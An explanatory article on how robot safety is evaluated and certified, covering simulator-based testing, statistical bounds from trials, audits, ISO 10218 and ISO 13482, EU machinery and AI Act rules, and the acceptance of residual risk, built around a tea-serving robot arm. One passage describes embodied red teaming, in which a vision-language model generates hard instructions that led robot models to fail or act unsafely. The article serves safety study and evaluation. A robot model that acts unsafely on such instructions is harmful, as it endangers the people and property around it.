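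A world model replaces a simulator's programmed physics with learned predictions. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team tested policies inside its video generator, Veo. The policy receives images of the scene and chooses a movement. Veo then generates what the robot's cameras would see next, and the policy responds to those images. To test an unfamiliar situation, the team edits the starting image, such as by adding an object to the table.

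The team checked the method against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The generated videos predicted well which versions would do better and which kinds of change would hurt performance most. The team also used edited scenes to search for behaviour that broke physical or semantic safety constraints.

A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two versions, but putting a limit on harm requires knowing its actual rate. A video model can also generate convincing video with the wrong physics, such as a tilted mug that doesn't spill. Video models are more useful for finding gaps in the specification. If an engineer adds a laptop to the image and the robot arm carries the mug over it, the engineer has found a missing rule, whether or not the video shows the tea spilling.

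Question-and-answer tests such as ASIMOV need no simulator, but, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues found, good answers don't guarantee safe behaviour in a robot.

### Physical trials without a failure

Suppose the real arm makes $n$ deliveries and harms nothing. If each delivery independently causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

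$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot caused harm in at least 1 in 10,000 deliveries, it would complete 30,000 trials without harm less than one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without harm. If one trial causes harm, it takes about 47,000 trials in total.

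XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, can run 480 physical trials a day on six workstations, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). At that pace, 30,000 trials would take about two months, and people would have to label the collisions in all of them, as they do in XDOF's tests. In a home that orders tea four times a day, the same number of trials would take more than 20 years. Even then, a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough, because 10,000 such homes would together have four harmful deliveries a day.

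The bound also assumes that observers notice every harm. If they notice only half, because some laptops fail a week after the spill, the bound doubles.

Each trial of the third question needs a new user. Engineers could fill the mug with cold water, put a broken laptop on the table and see whether the user stops the arm in time. Anyone who has already seen the trick will be ready for it, so a second trial with the same person would not be a fair test. Even if all 20 users in a trial succeed, up to 14% of similar users might still fail.

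### A new user, home or software version

The calculation applies only to deliveries like the ones in the trials. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 trials had a laptop on the table. Those 300 harmless trials bound the rate of harm with a laptop present at about 1%. In a home where half of all deliveries involve a laptop, the overall bound is therefore about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. In general, if every situation is at most $k$ times as common in a new home as in the trials, the bound becomes $3k/n$. In this example, $k$ is 50. If the trials never included a laptop, no finite $k$ exists and the trials provide no bound for that home.

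Trials in the same home also resemble each other, so for a claim about homes, $n$ is the number of homes rather than deliveries. If the 30,000 deliveries took place in 100 homes, $n$ is 100, and up to 3% of all homes could still have some feature, such as a glass table, that regularly makes the arm fail. Similarly, an arm that has served 100 people safely might still be dangerous for 3% of people, perhaps those with a tremor.

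Small changes to a room can reduce a robot's performance. Liu, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, added mirrors to the scene and kept the tasks, success criteria and trained policies the same. Many of the policies did worse, often because they treated reflections as real objects.

After a software update, the count of clean trials restarts from zero, because the new version may make different mistakes. In XDOF's results, no model had unfolded a T-shirt in 143 valid attempts before November 2026, which put the 95% upper bound on the models' average success rate at about 2%. 量子位 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then did it. The bound was correct for the earlier models but did not apply to the new one. An update could just as suddenly introduce a new failure, such as a new way of spilling tea.

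Some evidence can remain valid after an update to the task policy. If the filter, its sensors and the motors stay the same, a proof about the filter still holds, because it doesn't depend on the task policy. The developer then has to repeat only the tests of whatever the filter doesn't cover, though for the tea arm that includes the laptop.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

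An imperfect simulator can still reduce the number of physical trials if engineers measure its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They repeat each real trial in simulation with the same starting conditions, and use the differences to correct the average from a much larger set of simulated runs:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i - S_i'\right)$$

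Here $S_j$ is 1 if simulated run $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $R_i$ is the result of real trial $i$, and $S_i'$ is the result of its simulated copy.

Suppose the tea arm delivers the mug in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 40 times in simulation and 36 times in reality, and the two results disagree in six pairs. Subtracting the 8-point gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 50 real trials alone would give the same estimate with a margin of about 12 points, and it would take about 83 real trials to reduce that to 10 without the simulator. In tests with real robots, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer physical trials with this method.

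This works well for common outcomes such as task success, but hardly helps with rare harm. What matters then is how often the arm causes harm in reality after the simulator has predicted none:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{simulated harm}) + P(\text{harm the simulator misses})$$

Only the paired trials provide evidence about the last term. If 300 pairs contain no missed harm, the term's upper bound is 3/300, or 1%, even with a million clean runs in simulation. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, engineers would again need about 30,000 real trials, unless they had another reason to trust the simulator.

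### What two success rates measured

Many published robot results are task success rates. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns against treating these as direct evidence of safety, because a robot can behave dangerously and still finish its task. Two results from November 2026 illustrate the problem.

Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid ran Google DeepMind's models on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技 reports a 96% success rate but says Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

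Without the number of trials, nobody can calculate how uncertain the 96% is. If it came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. With 960 successes in 1,000, the upper bound would be about 5%. The figure also measures only whether the brackets ended up in the right place, so a failure could be a bracket left in the bin or a blow to a worker, and a successful attempt might have included a bump.

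The figure also does not apply to other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, the same vision-language-action model had a success rate of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Moving the cup is the closest of these to serving tea.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps its notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It succeeded in all ten episodes of three tasks, including fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor,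 but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on each task.

Most of the success criteria concern only the result. The dishwasher task counts as a success if the dish rests in the rack and the robot's hands are away from it, even if the robot knocked something over on the way. Two tasks also limit spills, to 5% when making coffee and 20% when watering plants. These limits ignore where the liquid lands, so a robot watering plants could pour a fifth of the water onto a laptop and still pass. The navigation task comes closer to measuring safety. Artificial Analysis reports that in every episode, every model reached the goal without moving a package.

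A success may not even show that the robot followed its instruction. When a scene allows only one sensible task, a robot can complete it without using the instruction. An arm that brings the only mug on the table might therefore pass a test of "bring the mug" and later ignore "go round the laptop". Le Fil Robotique's *RoboFollow* (2026) describes a benchmark from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that uses scenes where several tasks are possible, so the robot needs the instruction to choose between them.

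When the size of a trial is known, it allows a rough upper bound on the rate of harm. A wheeled humanoid at a Siemens factory moved containers for just over eight hours at 60 moves an hour, with a success rate above 90%, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026). Even if none of those 480 or so moves harmed anyone, the upper bound would be 0.6% per move, or roughly one harmful move every three hours. The true rate is probably far lower, but a single shift cannot show that. The readiness scale in Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* includes safety thresholds only in its definition of production deployment, the stage after a pilot.

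### Audits of learned policies

An audit examines a robot's behaviour directly instead of relying on a task score. In the procedure Bharadhwaj proposes, several people watch a trained robot perform each task and divide its motion into short stretches. They mark a stretch as acceptable only if it is safe and in line with human preferences. The share of acceptable stretches for each task goes on a specification sheet that comes with the robot, so buyers can decide which tasks to give it.

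Bharadhwaj's example of a robot moving a cup of water near electronics closely resembles the tea arm. An auditor who sees the cup pass over the electronics can mark that part of the motion as unacceptable even though no written rule forbids it. Auditors can therefore answer part of the second question.

The sheet could still mislead a buyer. An arm that spends one second of a ten-second delivery above the keyboard scores 90%, the same as an arm that annoys the user by pausing for a second. Combining the auditors' marks can also hide a disagreement. If three people watch and only the laptop's owner objects, a majority vote approves the route. The sheet would be more useful if it listed the worst stretches and who objected to them.

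Bharadhwaj also suggests having auditors monitor training and, whenever they reject a stretch of behaviour, replace the reward with another from a prepared set. He acknowledges that this isn't yet practical, because people cannot watch a robot train for days and would have to write suitable alternative rewards in advance.

Software can do some of the searching. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to generate difficult instructions that fit a scene. Leading language-controlled robot models failed or behaved unsafely on them. A single failure proves that a problem exists. But because the instructions are chosen to be difficult, the share of failures does not estimate how often the robot would fail in ordinary use, and the $3/n$ bound is not justified when the search finds no failures.

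### Testing the specification against people's expectations

An engineer can test the specification more directly by asking people about a delivery before the robot makes it. The engineer shows the scene and the instruction to the people the delivery could affect, including the daughter who owns the laptop and a visitor who only walks past. Each person says separately what they expect the arm to do and what it must not do. The engineer then runs the arm and compares its motion with the answers.

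When the arm does something a person ruled out, the engineer checks the specification. If the specification also forbids it, the arm has broken a constraint. If not, either the specification has a gap or two people want incompatible things. When the arm surprises someone without doing anything they ruled out, that person misunderstands how it works, which could lead them to give it a bad instruction later. Sinha and colleagues add that people may feel unsafe around a robot if they can't predict how it will respond to a command, even if it never causes harm.

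Engineers can also estimate how often further people would raise a concern that nobody has raised yet. Fu and colleagues stopped asking a language model for possible goals once few of its proposals were new, and the formula they used also works for people's answers. Suppose 200 people each name the outcome they would most want to prevent, and 10 outcomes come up only once. About 10/200, or 5%, of further people like them would name something new. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the missing concerns are. It also leaves out harms that nobody thinks of when asked, such as a blanket that catches fire an hour after the robot puts it down. To find those harms, engineers have to return to the home later and see what has happened.

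Someone who has watched the arm cross the laptop every day for a month will expect it to, and may no longer list it as something to prevent. The comparison is therefore more informative when made with people who have never seen the arm work.

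## Standards, law and the acceptance of remaining risk

Some risk remains however much engineers test the arm. Safety standards and product law govern the decision about whether that risk is low enough for the arm to go on sale. Many of the standards were written for factories, where the task is fixed and the people nearby are trained.

### How engineers certify a robot

Certification starts with a hazard analysis. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson et al., 2020) describes the usual methods. In a *hazard and operability study*, analysts apply guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "too late" to each of the robot's functions. For the tea arm's function "carry the mug", "too fast" could mean a spill, and "too late" could mean that an impatient person reaches for the moving mug.

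*System-theoretic process analysis* models the whole system as a controlled process instead of dividing it into functions. This makes it easier to find cases where the robot ends up in an unsafe state even though no function fails and the robot meets its requirements. The tea arm crossing the laptop is such a case, so this method suits a partially aligned robot better. But Gleirscher and colleagues note that the quality of the result depends on the analyst, who in this example would still have to think of the laptop.

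The analysts then rate each hazard by likelihood and severity, and choose measures against it. *Intrinsic* measures, such as lightweight parts and soft surfaces, need no control equipment, while *functional* measures, such as an emergency stop, do. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that what a robot holds is often more dangerous than the robot. For the tea arm, a mug with a sealed lid would be an intrinsic measure. Whatever the arm's objective, the lid would protect the laptop, the person's lap and even a hearing aid on the table that nobody had listed. It would have to stay shut until the mug was standing on the table.

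A functional measure needs a stated reliability. In ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, performance level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to do its job, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If 10,000 homes each ran a tea-serving arm for an hour a day, that would be 3.65 million hours and fewer than four dangerous failures a year. The figure doesn't include harm that happens while every safety function is working, such as tea spilled on a laptop that no function protects.

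Two of these functions stop the robot. A sensor triggers a *protective stop*, for example when someone comes too close, and the robot can resume once the area is clear. A person triggers an *emergency stop* and has to reset it before the robot can move again. Gleirscher and colleagues also describe a *safety-rated monitored stop*, which holds the robot still with its motors powered. This would suit the tea arm, because the motors could keep the mug level.

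Engineers have long proposed using a separate safety monitor to trigger such stops. Separation protects the stop from the task program's mistakes. It also makes certification practical, because an assessor can fully examine a small, fixed safety controller but not a vision-language-action model.

### What ISO 10218 covers and leaves out

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition took nearly eight years to write. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition explicitly states requirements for safety functions that the old one often only implied. It also divides robots into Class I and Class II, with different requirements for their safety functions, specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I arm, and adds cybersecurity requirements, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

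The new edition incorporates the rules for people and robots working together from ISO/TS 15066, the specification behind the separation distances discussed earlier. Whether people can safely work beside an arm also depends on the gripper, the load and the workplace, since even a gentle arm is dangerous when it holds a knife. The edition therefore refers to collaborative *applications*.

Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished installation. Both parts exclude medical and healthcare uses, aids for physically impaired people, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. The tea arm falls under at least two of these exclusions. Neither part covers hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid, so very hot tea might need a separate assessment even in a factory.

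ANSI notes that designers can apply the safety principles of ISO 10218 to non-industrial robots. But if a company advertises a home robot as "certified to ISO 10218", the certificate is evidence only about the arm's safety in a factory, around trained adults.

### Standards for service robots and humanoids

ISO 13482 is the closest standard for a home robot. Its current edition, from ISO (2014), covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. A revision will extend it to service robots in personal and commercial use, with more on physical contact and safety functions. The revision became a final draft in July 2025, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

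The revised standard will not cover medical robots, and European law can treat a product intended to compensate for a disability as a medical device. If the tea arm is sold to help people who cannot lift a mug, it might therefore fall outside both ISO 10218 and ISO 13482.

Humanoids fall into a different gap in the standards. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 leaves out factories. Humanoids need their own standard partly because cutting the power, the usual last resort, can make a balancing robot fall on someone. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill the gap in industrial settings, but it will not apply to a humanoid that serves tea at home. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, an earlier stage than the revision of ISO 13482 had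 reached.

### What European law requires of a robot that learns

Standards are mostly voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised one can presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. In the European Union, those requirements come mainly from the AI Act and the law on machinery. Both are changing, and several important rules do not apply yet.

| Date | What applies |
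|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, takes machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules begin for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery must apply by then |

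In December 2026, a new robot still has to meet the 2006 directive. Its replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), aims to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property, so damage to a laptop can count as harm. It defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Under the regulation, software can be a safety component.

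The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space, keep records of safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at all times. It also requires an independent body to assess any machine in which self-evolving software based on machine learning performs a safety function. A tea arm with a learned task policy and a fixed safety filter might avoid this assessment, because the part that learns does not provide the safety function. The arm would need the assessment if its safety function relied on a network that kept learning to recognise hands.

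The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates or increases a risk requiring new protective measures. If the manufacturer planned for the arm to learn, that learning is not a substantial modification, even if it leads to a new hazard. The original risk assessment therefore has to cover whatever the arm might learn, which is hard if its learning is open-ended.

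Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the risk remaining from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, is judged acceptable. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, this article will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

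KAN, a German occupational safety body, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, present the trade unions' case against it. They describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law lacks.

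Their description of a gap until 2028 needs some qualification, because the high-risk rules for products had not started to apply, and the Omnibus also postponed them for other products by a year, to August 2028. The Machinery Regulation also has its own rules for learning systems, including the one on records. Their stronger objection is that nobody knows how fully the new requirements will reproduce the old ones. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) likewise concludes that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

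The tea arm's legal position also depends on how its manufacturer describes it. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by other European rules on electrical or radio equipment, and the tea arm might count as one. If the arm is a medical device instead, Article 9(5) could apply to it directly from August 2028, because the Omnibus moved only machinery.

Under the amended AI Act, software that only provides convenience is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A task policy whose failure could scald someone would seem to qualify as one. But a policy that carries tea over someone's lap as designed has not malfunctioned in the narrow engineering sense, so a manufacturer that assessed only malfunctions could miss this hazard.

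### A safety case for the tea arm

Gleirscher and colleagues describe a structured argument with evidence as a fundamental part of certification. A safety case for the tea arm could start from the claim that, under the stated conditions, the arm delivers hot drinks with acceptably low risk to the people in the room and their belongings.

The stated conditions are the arm's operational design domain. The arm is fixed to a table in a well-lit room, serves one seated adult who can work the stop switch, and carries one mug of a tested size and weight. Visitors may walk past, but no small child may be within reach of the table. The arm must also detect when a condition no longer holds. If a toddler runs in, it must put the mug down somewhere safe instead of just stopping.

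Three sub-claims support the main one:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The arm keeps its limits on contact, speed and tilt | A proof for the safety filter, measured braking and camera errors, tests with one part disabled at a time | The mug may hide a hand from the camera |
| Those limits cover the harms people care about | Hazard analysis, interviews with users and visitors, trials with unfamiliar objects, follow-up visits | Nobody may have thought of the harm |
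| People can correct what is left | Trials of the stop switch with new users, tests that the brakes hold a full mug without power | A mug can tip before anyone reacts |

A rough calculation shows which sub-claim is the weakest link. Harm occurs if the arm breaks a limit, or if a hazard arises that no limit covers and nobody corrects it in time:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{limit broken}) + P(\text{uncovered hazard}) \times P(\text{no correction in time})$$

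Suppose the arm breaks a limit in one delivery in 100,000, an uncovered hazard arises in one in 1,000, and people correct half of those hazards in time. The bound is then 51 harmful deliveries in 100,000. A filter ten times as reliable would lower it only to about 50, but halving the uncovered hazards would lower it to 26. These numbers are invented, and the probability of an uncovered hazard is the hardest of the three to measure. Even so, a manufacturer with a good filter should probably look for missing constraints before improving the proof.

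The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme publishes guidance on the third sub-claim. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon observes that assistive robots often share the work of reducing risk with their users. For example, a robot may warn that the oven is on, but the user has to switch it off. A user who finds the robot irritating may ignore its warnings or turn it off, which makes the robot less safe. Menon recommends that when a user's engagement falls too low, the robot should delay or drop routine prompts and interrupt only for safety reasons.

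The tea arm could follow this advice by asking fewer questions, so that the user doesn't approve every route without looking. But it has to identify which questions concern safety. If its objective has no term for laptops, it may classify "May I cross the laptop?" as routine and stop asking. The hazard analysis, not the arm's own estimate of what matters, should therefore determine which questions the arm must always ask.

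### When remaining misalignment is acceptable

A safety case can estimate the remaining risk, but someone still has to judge whether that risk is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues point out that neither the AI Act nor the US government's risk management framework for AI fully defines "acceptable". In *Acceptable Misalignment*, they try to supply the missing principles for robots that keep learning.

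One argument starts from the claim that full alignment is impossible. Robots could be built to make their own moral judgements, but nobody knows how to do this, it might require something like consciousness, and such robots could still settle on different values. The alternative is to give robots a set of values, which raises the difficulties described earlier of choosing, updating and encoding them.

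Some of these difficulties justify the word "impossible" better than others. When a parent and a daughter want incompatible things, no engineering can satisfy both. Changing values and awkward exceptions are more practical problems, which frequent updates could reduce. The argument therefore shows that nobody can guarantee full alignment, not that every robot will be misaligned in a way that matters. That is enough to justify asking next what would make the remaining incidents acceptable.

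They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so designers limit the height of the equipment and soften the ground. Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions for residual risk:

- It must be *limited*. This depends on likelihood and severity, but also on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be undone, and whether small harms could add up.
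- It must be *justified*. A low risk may still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users, and people may put up with a technology only because they lack information or alternatives.
- The judgement must stay *modifiable*. As summers get hotter, for instance, playground equipment that used to be safe has started to burn children.

Robots would then enter society in four stages, as a controlled social experiment that people can change or stop:

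1. In *system alignment*, developers make the robot robust and ensure that its appearance matches its abilities. A tea arm should not have painted eyes that suggest it can see a toddler behind it.
2. In *context alignment*, a group of experts and other stakeholders decides where the robot may work. The group can accept the remaining risk, reject it, or require changes to the robot or its surroundings.
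3. In *normative alignment*, an organisation such as a hospital or museum introduces the robot gradually, with several people overseeing it. The outcome is a list of permitted behaviours that limits what the robot may learn later.
4. In *individual alignment*, people use the robot at home within those limits. Van Lier and colleagues suggest licences for specialised robots, insurance, and teams that can remove a dangerous one, much as authorities deal with aggressive dogs.

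People live safely with dogs without sharing their values, because a dog's body and past behaviour show fairly well what it might do. A robot's body also limits what it can do, since an arm bolted to a table cannot reach people in another room, but its past behaviour is a less reliable guide because a software update can change what thousands of robots do overnight. A robot should therefore return to an earlier stage after any update that could change how it behaves around people.

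The third stage may also miss hazards that appear only in the fourth. If nobody in the care home keeps a laptop on the tea table, the list of permitted behaviours drawn up there would not cover laptops. The arm could then complete every stage and still carry tea over a laptop in its first week at home.

### Who may accept a risk for someone else

Van Lier and colleagues make justification depend partly on who has the power to accept a risk, but they don't settle who may accept it on another person's behalf or who would oversee the four stages. Under the AI Act, the provider has to ensure that somebody judges the risk acceptable, even though the provider profits from selling the robot.

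The user of the tea arm can accept a small risk of being scalded to get tea, provided they understand the risk. They cannot accept a risk on behalf of their daughter or a visitor, though they could ask that person first or offer to pay for any damage.

A toddler cannot consent to risk. Parents accept some risks for their children, which is why playgrounds seem acceptable, but a child who might fall off a climbing frame also enjoys climbing it. The playground comparison does not justify exposing a toddler to the tea arm, because the toddler would bear that risk for somebody else's benefit.

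A reasonable rule would let one person accept a risk for another only if the possible harm is minor and repairable, or if the other person is in their care and benefits from taking the risk. In all other cases, the person exposed to the risk should be able to refuse it, for instance by asking that a robot arm stay parked while they are in the room.

The third stage is hard to reconcile with this rule. Hospitals, schools and care homes can provide more supervision than a private home. But introducing robots there first exposes patients, pupils and residents to them while unwanted behaviour is still being found, and many of these people cannot easily leave. Van Lier and colleagues say that people's well-being must be central to the experiment. Their second condition would also require giving patients, pupils and residents a real chance to refuse and a share of the benefit.

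### Whether the conditions can be measured

Trials can bound the likelihood of known harms, but van Lier and colleagues are mainly concerned with unknown ones. They warn against relying on imagined scenarios to prepare for unknown harms, because nobody knows how probable the scenarios are. Yet their first condition makes likelihood central to deciding whether a risk is limited, and nobody can assess the likelihood of a harm that nobody has imagined.

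Engineers can reduce some of the remaining risk by limiting how severe the harm could be. They can measure how hard a robot arm can push, how fast it can move and how hot its load is, without knowing what it will learn. If the arm carries only lidded mugs of tea that has cooled to drinking temperature, even an unforeseen mistake will probably do less harm. This approach works best for physical harm, since limits on force and heat do not prevent the harm a robot can do by handing someone the wrong medicine.

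The phrase "as far as reasonably possible", which van Lier and colleagues apply to reducing risk, can be interpreted differently by different people. A manufacturer may reject a slower arm as unreasonable because it would sell badly, even if a visitor thinks it is the obvious solution. The framework gives no numerical threshold, so two careful groups could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

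An auditor can check how the decision to accept a remaining risk was made, even though nobody can quantify how justified it was. The auditor can find out who was exposed, whether anyone asked them, whether they could refuse and who would pay for damage. If there is no record of these things, that is a reason to reject the decision, although even a good record does not prove that the decision was fair.

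Modifiability is the easiest condition to test. An inspector can check whether users know how to report harm, whether the manufacturer can withdraw a behaviour from every arm it has sold, and who has the authority to stop sales. But changing the decision later does not help the first person harmed, so being able to change it is a better reason to accept a risk of tea spilled on a table than a risk of permanent burns.
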